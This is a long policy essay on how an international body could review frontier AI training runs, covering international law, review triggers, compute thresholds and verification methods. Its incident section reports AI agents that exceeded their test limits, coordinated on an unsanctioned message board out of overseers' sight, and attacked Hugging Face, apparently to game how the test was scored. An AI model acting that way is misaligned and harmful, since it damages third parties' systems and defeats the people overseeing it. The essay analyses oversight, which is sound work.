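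The Corfu Channel judgment of 1949 extended the idea beyond pollution. After British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned the ships, because no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. But Britain later swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence, and the Court condemned that too. It said that a right of intervention for such purposes would be "reserved for the most powerful States". So Albania's failure to prevent harm didn't entitle Britain to investigate on Albanian territory.

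Argentina tested the duty in 2010 in the Pulp Mills case, over two mills that Uruguay had authorised on a shared river. The Court described prevention as a duty of due diligence: a state must make serious efforts but need not guarantee the result. Where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must assess the environmental impact beforehand, but it may decide what the assessment contains. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly but had not breached its duties to protect the river from pollution, and it didn't order the operating mill to close.

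The newest authority is the advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. The Court applied the duty to climate change, although some states had argued that it did not fit because the harm is global and builds up from many sources. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so a state can have a legal interest in it without being the victim. *Climate*, by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), also reports a duty to cooperate in good faith.

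Two features of the climate opinion bear on AI companies. In the official text circulated by the United Nations (2025), the General Assembly's question covers harm that states cause through omissions as well as acts. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) reports that inadequate regulation of private actors may also breach a state's obligations. A government could not avoid the duty on the grounds that a private company had caused the damage. The opinion is not binding, but Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* describes it as an authoritative interpretation of the law, adopted by all fifteen judges.

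It is harder to say whether the duty covers AI training. A training run confined to a data centre has few effects abroad apart from its emissions. The harm people fear would come later, if somebody misused the model or it acted out of control. The UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts, limited its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm to harm that activities cause through their physical consequences. A cyberattack that shuts down a foreign hospital might qualify, but the theft of data probably would not.

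Corfu Channel is a better fit, because it concerned the rights of other states in general. If agents in a training run were breaking into computers abroad and the host government knew, its position would be similar to Albania's. The 2026 intrusions into Hugging Face and an Australian health data portal make this more than theoretical. Governments still disagree about whether the duty binds them in computer networks. The Netherlands has said that it does, while the United States has said it has not found enough state practice to call due diligence a general obligation. In 2015, states included a similar expectation among the eleven UN norms for cyberspace, but *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in The Indian Express, points out that those norms remain voluntary.

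The due diligence argument is weakest for a future model that nobody can control, the danger that worries many supporters of an international body. Due diligence depends on the risk being foreseeable, and experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The law would be clearer if the UN's scientific panel, or tests that governments trusted, showed a specific danger in a specific kind of training run. A host government that ignored such evidence would have a much weaker claim that it had acted diligently.

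At present, the duty gives other states a respectable argument for asking what precautions a host government has taken, and perhaps for expecting an assessment and a warning. It gives them little basis for demanding that a run stop, and even a clear breach would not give the body a right to enter a data centre.

### Five steps against an unwilling state

The rules are easier to judge in a single case. Suppose a company is training a model in a country that has signed no treaty on training runs, and the body takes five steps of increasing severity.

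The body begins by asking the government and the company for data about the run. This is lawful without consent because both can refuse, and the government may even forbid the company to answer. But if officials of a member state entered the data centre to take the data, they would violate the host state's territorial sovereignty, and Corfu Channel makes it difficult to excuse them by their need for evidence. Lawyers disagree more about remote intrusions that copy files without damaging anything. The British government has maintained since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, while the French government holds that an intrusion into France's systems may violate its sovereignty.

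The body then publishes a finding that the company's safeguards are inadequate, which is also lawful without consent. The company may lose customers and the government may be embarrassed, but the government remains free to ignore the finding. If the body were a UN organ, the host might object under Article 2(7), but the objection would probably fail on Lauterpacht's reading and the Assembly's later practice. The legal position would change if the members attached a threat to the finding.

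Inspectors who visit a data centre at the government's invitation do not breach the rule against interference. The International Court of Justice noted that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had visited Nicaragua at its government's invitation and written two reports. The court also held that a government can consent to outside intervention but an opposition group cannot. A company is not an opposition group, and it may generally let private evaluators examine its model if national law allows, but inspectors who exercise official powers need the state's permission. Without a treaty, the government may limit or withdraw its invitation, so how the body would inspect depends heavily on what the parties agree beforehand.

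Lawyers disagree most about the fourth step, a recommendation that members stop selling chips to the country. The *Nicaragua* judgment supports the body, because the court found that a full trade embargo was not unlawful intervention. A refusal to sell one product therefore seems unlikely to qualify, provided that the sellers break no trade agreement. On this view, a state that withholds chips only declines to help the buyer and does not infringe its sovereignty.

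The opposing argument starts from the UN General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration, under which no state may "use or encourage the use of" economic measures to coerce another. Members that vote for a recommendation could be encouraging such measures even if they sell no chips themselves. A few companies make most of the advanced chips, so a joint refusal could leave the country with no other supplier and no real choice. The Court's single sentence on economic pressure concerned the measures before it and didn't establish that economic pressure can never be coercive.

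The *Nicaragua* precedent favors the body's position, but the purpose of a restriction and the host state's prior commitments also matter. A state that withholds chips because it fears someone will use them against it has a stronger case than one that withholds them until the buyer's government changes its industrial policy. If the host had promised by treaty to admit inspectors, pressure to keep that promise would not concern a matter it was free to decide. Whether such restrictions would work is a separate policy question.

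Finally, the body orders the company and its government to halt the run. A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it, so the order has no legal effect in the host country. Without a threat or action to back it, the order may not even amount to coercion. If members threatened force or sabotaged the data centre, they would be trying to coerce the host on a matter it is entitled to decide freely, which the rule of non-intervention prohibits. Force would also violate the Charter's ban on the use of force, unless the Security Council had authorised it or the host had launched an armed attack. Some governments might claim self-defence if they believed the model was about to cause a catastrophe, but in *Nicaragua* the judges allowed collective armed self-defence only against an armed attack, and an unfinished training run falls far short of one.

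The body could make requests and publish without a state's consent, and perhaps recommend economic pressure. It could inspect only if invited. A binding halt would require the state's consent in advance or an order from the Security Council, where the main AI powers have vetoes.

### What a company can claim

The principle of non-intervention protects states, so a company cannot invoke it to keep outsiders away from its training run. Only the host government can object to an intervention on that ground, and it can choose not to. If that government signs a treaty that opens the company's data centres to inspectors, it is exercising its sovereignty, even if the company dislikes the treaty.

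Companies have other protections under national law, which may protect trade secrets and property, limit searches and let a developer challenge an order in court. An investment treaty may also help a foreign-owned firm. These rights can affect how an inspection is done or whether the state owes compensation, and the drafters of a mandate would have to respect them. But they don't make the training run the company's "internal affair" as international law uses the term.

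OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support outside evaluation when they signed the Paris Call, but their signatures don't commit the American government, which could restrict the arrangement on security grounds. So a body that wanted reliable access would need an agreement with the state even if every developer in the country were willing.

The two kinds of claim are harder to separate when a state develops the model itself. The developer is then part of the government, perhaps of its armed forces, so an inspector's questions about the model are questions about national defence. If the founding text covered only companies, the body would have no authority over state training runs.

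### Positions on sovereignty over AI

The American government objects to international control of AI more openly than other governments do. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle the technology, according to The Indian Express. These are statements of policy, so they don't imply that a foreign request for information would be unlawful. The United States has also accepted a channel with China through which each side may hear about the other's incidents.

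China emphasises sovereignty but is more favourable to the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for respect for national sovereignty and equal rights for all countries to develop AI. It supported discussing an international institution within the UN and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a position plainly aimed at American chip restrictions. China therefore takes a broader view of economic coercion than the Court did in 1986, and would probably resist a body that recommended withholding chips from it.

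The United States therefore benefits from the freedom to end trade, which the Court recognised in a case the United States otherwise largely lost, while China benefits from a strict reading of the Declaration.

Smaller states often use sovereignty as an argument for international rules, since they have little say over models that foreign companies train. Kenya, Singapore and other signatories of the Call for Control want AI to develop in line with international law and under human control. They also want oversight that doesn't widen the gap in access between countries. Mia Mottley's demand at Bridgetown for a way to switch systems off fits this argument too, since non-intervention protects a country's control over AI within its own borders.

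In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) tried to reconcile these positions. He distinguished between sovereignty over infrastructure such as data centres, the ambition to train frontier models, and the right to regulate AI at home. He proposed binding rules only for loss of control over the most advanced systems and for their misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks. States would keep full discretion over matters such as content, data and industrial policy. His model was banking regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system and left most other banking rules to each country.

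Stauffacher argued that avoiding an outcome that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country's development. This argument is persuasive for a state that will never train such a model, but less so for the United States or China, which would bear nearly all the restrictions and may doubt that the danger is real. This does not undermine his narrower point that rules based on what a model can do, rather than who built it, apply equally to both rivals. Each is more likely to consent to a limit that also restrains the other.

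Countries without frontier developers may still withhold their consent. Stauffacher cited a 2024 UN count in which 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He expected them to reject binding rules that seemed designed to preserve other countries' lead. He proposed that the agreement setting those rules also give them access to computing power and open models, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty combined restrictions with a promise to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. Many governments in the Global South think the nuclear powers did too little to keep that promise, so they may ask for access before they accept restrictions on AI.

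## Which training runs would come before the body, and when

States that agree to let an international body review frontier AI must also decide what triggers a review. The trigger could be a developer's plan for a very large training run, test results showing a dangerous ability, a serious incident, or a request from a party to the treaty. The choice affects how early the body learns of a danger and whose information it has to rely on.

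### A planned run above a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies to a training run. Developers can estimate the size of a run before it starts:

C = 6ND

C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The factor of six is a rule of thumb. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models N counts only the parameters used.

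A training run with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). The run's compute is nine times the EU threshold and slightly below the American ones.

The developer makes the report and can do so early because it chooses N and D in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. No other trigger gives such reliable notice before a run begins, so proposals to stop training altogether depend on this one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any run beyond a critical size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of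 Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) also defines its limits on training in FLOP.

The formula covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Each attempt uses computing power, and the developer may discard most of them. In the example, later training that added 11% to the total would cross the American line. California's law counts such training, but researchers disagree about whether a threshold should, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). The formula also omits failed experiments and the computing power used for any larger model whose answers served as training data.

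Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggested a broader measure. Each company would log all the computing power it uses, in hours of chip time, and label it by purpose, such as research or serving customers. The log could reveal a shift towards developing more capable models even if no single training run would show it. But it would cover months of activity, so a treaty would still have to define when a case opens.

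Gains in training efficiency also weaken a fixed compute threshold over time. If training becomes three times more efficient every year, an ability that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP will take a ninth of that, or about 10^25, two years later. Soon afterwards, a developer could reach it without crossing the EU's threshold.

Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After two years the example would need between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold. The estimate covers pretraining up to 2023, so it is a weak guide to gains from reinforcement learning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic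 guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale and that small models have improved much more slowly. If so, small developers will take longer to catch up than the Epoch estimate implies.

Most of the thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected for international agreements are lower than those in existing laws. The table applies both sets to the example.

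| Threshold in FLOP | Law or proposal | Consequence above it | Run of 9 × 10^25 | Same ability two years later, at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | International regulation | Covered | Covered |
| 10^23 | Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model | Covered | Covered |
| 10^24 | Trager and others | The developer needs a licence | Covered | Covered |
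| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the developer | Covered | On the line |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge | Prohibition | Covered | Not covered |
| 10^26 | California and New York | Safety duties for the developer | Covered only if later training adds 11% | Not covered |

A low threshold may also cover small companies. The technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft US bill by Anthropic that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He thought it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). One remedy is to add a test of company size. Anthropic's own policy framework would cover only developers whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).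 But a size test exempts a small company even if its model is unsafe. The California Legislature (2025) acknowledged in the findings attached to SB 53, its frontier AI law, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### A capability threshold found in testing

Tests of what a model can do come closer to the actual concern. The Call for Control published by the President of Finland would have an institution convene states when these tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer or an outside evaluator would report the result, but only once there is a model to test.

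The results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests whose results almost anyone would accept as grounds for a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could build a weapon with the model's help. Easier tests can also mislead, because small changes in a question's wording may change the score. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

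On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber capabilities, a danger level in its safety framework. OpenAI had both defined the level and decided that the model had reached it. Another developer with the same results might have used a different scale or concluded that the evidence fell short, and no international authority could have corrected it.

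If the announcement had been the trigger, governments would also have had only two days to meet before OpenAI began to release the model on 3 September. OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, so a treaty that counted serious doubt as a trigger would have given governments almost four weeks. That rule seems better, although it would give developers a reason to be less candid about their doubts.

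Independent evaluators would reduce reliance on the developer, but they need access to its models and are often paid by it. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has suggested that state officials, rather than companies, assign the auditors. Governments can also obstruct testing. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the British institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

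On 30 November Amodei proposed legally requiring companies to assess risk before they train an advanced model or use one internally. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That would give a reviewer time to test the new model first. An assessment made before training is less reliable because it relies on predictions of abilities that nobody can measure yet.

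### A serious incident

Review triggered by an incident does not depend on a forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

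The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers. If a treaty had required developers to report such an event within the 15 days that California allows for critical safety incidents, the report would have been due on 4 August, counting from OpenAI's discovery. It would have been due on 22 July under the 48-hour limit that Newsom's panel recommends. METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

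So even under the faster rule, the body would have received the case nine days after the attack ended, too late to protect Hugging Face. It could still have warned other developers and asked OpenAI to suspend similar tests. The trigger would also have caught a danger that the others could easily miss, because the danger appeared during a test, before any decision about release, and a notice about the size of the training run would not have covered how agents behave in groups.

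Developers have to report an incident only if it meets the legal definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California told reporters the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a treaty had copied these definitions, the body might not have received a report of the attack, which was the clearest warning of the year.

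The threshold for reporting should therefore be much lower than the threshold for stopping anything. Anthropic's draft bill sets separate thresholds. Developers would have to report major safety incidents to the US Department of Commerce, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But to block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Baker Botts noted that no recently disclosed incident had caused harm on that scale.

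Australia is considering broader incident reporting after an OpenAI agent entered a government health portal. Officials who reviewed the case recommended exploring protections for people who report near misses as well as actual incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Broader reporting brings in many trivial reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how incident information is sorted among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. An international body with a small staff would have to sort reports from many countries.

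Companies may also hesitate to report if the report can be used against them. The week Newsom's panel published its advice, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Piper Alderman pointed out that the Australian plan doesn't yet limit how the information companies disclose in incident reports can be used. A treaty could let the body use reports only for safety, while leaving national courts free to gather their own evidence.

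About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents and set standards for containing models. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who didn't sign, has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than a danger to humanity. His argument is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from an incident, but faulty containment is still worth reporting when it could affect other people's computers.

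### A request by a party

A government could ask for a review at any time, including before a run begins, because of intelligence, a leak or a complaint from its own citizens. It would not have to show that anyone had crossed a numerical threshold, so a request would be the natural trigger for cases that the treaty's drafters did not foresee.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent from arms control. Its parties may request a challenge inspection when they suspect a violation, as Scholefield and colleagues mention, but none had done so by 2025, twenty-eight years after the convention took effect. A formal accusation is a serious diplomatic step, and the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. Smaller states may also be reluctant to accuse a country that supplies their chips or AI services. A secret training run could therefore escape this trigger because no other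 state knows about it or because those that do are unwilling to report it.

Information from inside companies would help the body. SB 53 requires a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents to a state office, according to a summary by the California Legislature. Newsom's panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. An international body could receive similar reports without opening a case on each one, and pass credible concerns to the governments that may request a review.

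The opposite danger is that states make requests to delay a rival or learn its secrets. A treaty could require the requesting state to give reasons, and let the body reject a request without examining the model. Weak requests for mediation are less of a concern because mediation needs both governments' agreement.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty combines a compute threshold with tests of the model. An early version, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, would let developers build more general AI if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002% a year, a figure taken from the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues developed the proposal further in 2025. They would leave the compute threshold and its calculation method to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies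 that test models, rather than set a FLOP figure themselves.

Above the threshold, the developer would undergo audits of three kinds:

- Institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. They would have some access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors could check information security, including whether outsiders might steal the model.
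- Auditors would also examine how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously, much as the IAEA interviews employees at nuclear plants.

The institutes would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. They could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risks stay below set levels. This would put much of the burden of proof on the developer. The weakest part of the proposal is measuring those risks. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will fail from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has a comparable method for loss of control over AI. A limit of 0.002% a year would therefore imply more precision than the evidence supports.

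The proposal is also unclear about who could order a pause. The summary by Scholefield and colleagues gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development". In the detailed recommendations, an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable, and the treaty's member states must then ensure that the pause happens. The second version is easier to reconcile with state consent because foreign officials would not give orders to a company, but the host government would still have a binding duty to act on a technical judgment.

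It matters which institute makes that judgment. Sensitive tests may require security clearance, so an institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country, and the others would then have to accept its results. The proposal has no procedure for settling a disagreement in which, for example, the American institute approves a model but its Chinese counterpart thinks the tests were inadequate. An international body could settle such disagreements by reviewing the testing method, even if it never saw the model.

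### Who should update the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As companies spend more on computing, ordinary frontier runs grow and more developers exceed the threshold. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which can keep their runs below it. A regulator that wants to follow only the largest developers will raise the threshold over time, while one that wants to keep a particular dangerous ability under review will have to lower it. The parties should agree on the threshold's purpose before they choose who may change it.

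Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties to their proposed treaty review the compute threshold at least once a year in Geneva, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a sixth in two months and by two-thirds in a year, so a threshold set at one annual meeting would be rather out of date by the next.

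The power to adjust which developers a law covers is politically sensitive. An early version of SB 53 gave this power to California's attorney general, but legislators removed that provision. Instead, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the state's technology department sends legislators an annual report with recommendations, and they decide whether to change the law. The EU delegates such revisions to officials, which is faster.

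Technical institutes are best placed to propose a new threshold, as Scholefield and colleagues argue, but lowering it would bring more companies, and perhaps more countries, under obligations that their governments never examined. A treaty could let the institutes adjust the threshold within fixed limits and require the parties' approval for changes beyond them. Many conventions of the International Maritime Organization use a related procedure, in which technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough states object. Adopting that procedure would keep the threshold current while leaving governments a way to refuse changes.

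### Military training runs

Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would "ideally" cover civilian and military models from both companies and governments. Existing law is narrower. For example, the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

An exemption would be hard to limit, because training a general-purpose model may look the same whatever the model is later used for. A company could train a model for the public and later sell it to the armed forces, or a government could describe a commercial run as a defence project to keep reviewers away. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP in either case.

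But some triggers would be harder for a defence ministry to accept than others. Capability tests would reveal what a weapon system can do, and few governments would let foreigners run them. Giving notice of a training run's size would reveal less, although rivals could still use it to judge the scale of a programme. A duty to report incidents that affect other countries may be the easiest to accept. If AI agents escaped from a military laboratory and entered a foreign hospital's network, the laboratory's government would have a strong interest in explaining that it had not ordered an attack.

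## How the body would see what it reviews

Once a trigger opens a case, the body's staff have to find out what is happening in a data centre and a model that belong to somebody else. They depend on the developer or the host state for access to documents, machines and people. Inspectors could do much of this work with existing methods if governments let them in, but most of the technology that might replace a visit is unfinished.

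### One review, from declaration to finding

Suppose the company in the earlier example plans its run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a country that has accepted review. It declares through its government where the run will take place, how many chips of which type it will use, when training will start and end, and which tests it plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes many checks in which the monitored party first makes a claim like this and then grants enough access for someone else to confirm it.

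Inspectors would first check that a random sample of the declared chips is in place, and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also covers suppliers' documents, satellite images and the IAEA's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. In a data centre, they would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

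Inspectors can then test the company's log of chip use with some arithmetic. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a common data-centre chip of 2023. The run needs

9 × 10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 3600) = 6.25 × 10^7 chip-hours

With 30,000 chips, the declared run takes about 87 days. But a data centre with 50,000 chips provides 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the declared run needs only 62.5 million. The remaining 45.5 million would be enough for a second run of about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company has to show what else the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre passes if its unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

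Chip records don't show what a model can do, so evaluators have to test it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) distinguishes tests of abilities such as hacking, searches for bad behaviour such as lying, and assessments of a company's safety procedures. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results about anything beyond the settings tested.

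Evaluators therefore also want background information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning those models produce before answering. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose in the public version.

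The review's finding may be more complicated than a pass or a fail. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A government deciding whether to ask for a pause would need to know both conclusions and what the reviewers could not check.

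### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors see enough to answer an agreed question and no more. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, a state undergoing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present, and restrict inspectors to some of the buildings, which they choose at random. A state that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way, because otherwise it could use managed access to avoid answering.

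How well this would work for AI depends on the question. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, inspectors need chip records but not the model. To find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon, they need to use it but don't need a copy. Scher and Thiergart describe trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code approved by both parties. An evaluator could test the model there without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the test questions.

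Secrets are much harder to protect when reviewers ask why a model misbehaved or how fast a company is progressing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property may also be evidence of risk. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasoning that depends on the missing evidence.

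An international body would face a further difficulty because rival governments would read its confidential reports. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive facilities to rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The body could also keep the evidence on site and give governments only the conclusion and a description of what inspectors saw. Governments would accept such a report more easily from a team of mixed nationality, since each could ask its own experts on the team whether they agreed with it.

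### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart made the demanding assumption that a state might spend billions of dollars to break an agreement in secret. They concluded that most of the methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used, but that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. A government that wants an agreement soon will therefore have to accept visits from foreign inspectors, while one that dislikes such visits may prefer to wait for better chips.

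The table gives their estimates, which date from November 2024.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Who owns the chips and where they are | High feasibility, less than a year |
| Physical inspections and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay in place | Possible immediately, given access |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | The chips can serve users but not take part efficiently in a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
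| Secure processor fitted beside a chip | The chip's location and, in some designs, what it is doing | One to two years to develop a version that confirms location, about another year to produce and fit it |
| Location check built into new chips | The chip's general location, without a visit | At least two years, and over a year more to replace much of the existing stock |
| Re-running part of the declared work | The declared computation really took place | Needs a data centre that all parties trust, which would be hard to arrange |
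| Testing a model in a protected environment | Evaluators have the right model and neither side reveals secrets | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a powerful state |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of claims, including how a developer works | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |

The development times count from when someone funds the work, so methods marked "two years" may not be ready in December 2026. The methods at the top of the table are better at showing where chips are than what the chips are doing. Even for location, a registry would have to start with millions of chips that nobody has tracked centrally.

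### How much random inspections would find

Suppose that states have declared 200 data centres and the body picks 10 at random to inspect each quarter. One site is breaking the rules throughout the year, and an inspection always detects a violation. In any quarter, the inspectors have a 5% chance of visiting that site and a 95% chance of missing it. With a new draw every quarter, the chance of finding the violation within a year is

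1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. To raise it to 90%, the body would have to inspect 88 sites every quarter, which means 352 visits a year instead of 40. If an inspection detected a violation only half the time, the original 40 visits would find it with a probability of about 10%.

The example also assumes more time than inspectors might have. An 87-day run would last less than a quarter of a year, so inspectors might have only one draw, with a 5% chance of arriving while the run was under way. Once it ended, they would depend on records.

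A 19% risk may still deter a government that has a lot to lose from exposure. But the body would do better to choose most of its visits using the chip registry, suppliers' records and reports from employees, and keep random inspections as a supplement. A sample of declared sites also cannot include undeclared ones.

### The embedded evaluators

The closest existing practice to a full review is embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which outsiders work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators can follow a model through training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In that 18 September announcement,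 Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will fund this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company they assess.

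The arrangement with METR looks more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic said it cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. At the lowest of its three levels, they investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

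METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, after spending about eleven weeks on internal data and interviews. The work came from an earlier arrangement, which a co-founder of the company described as separate from the September pledge. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. No outsider could have made that estimate with much confidence from public information.

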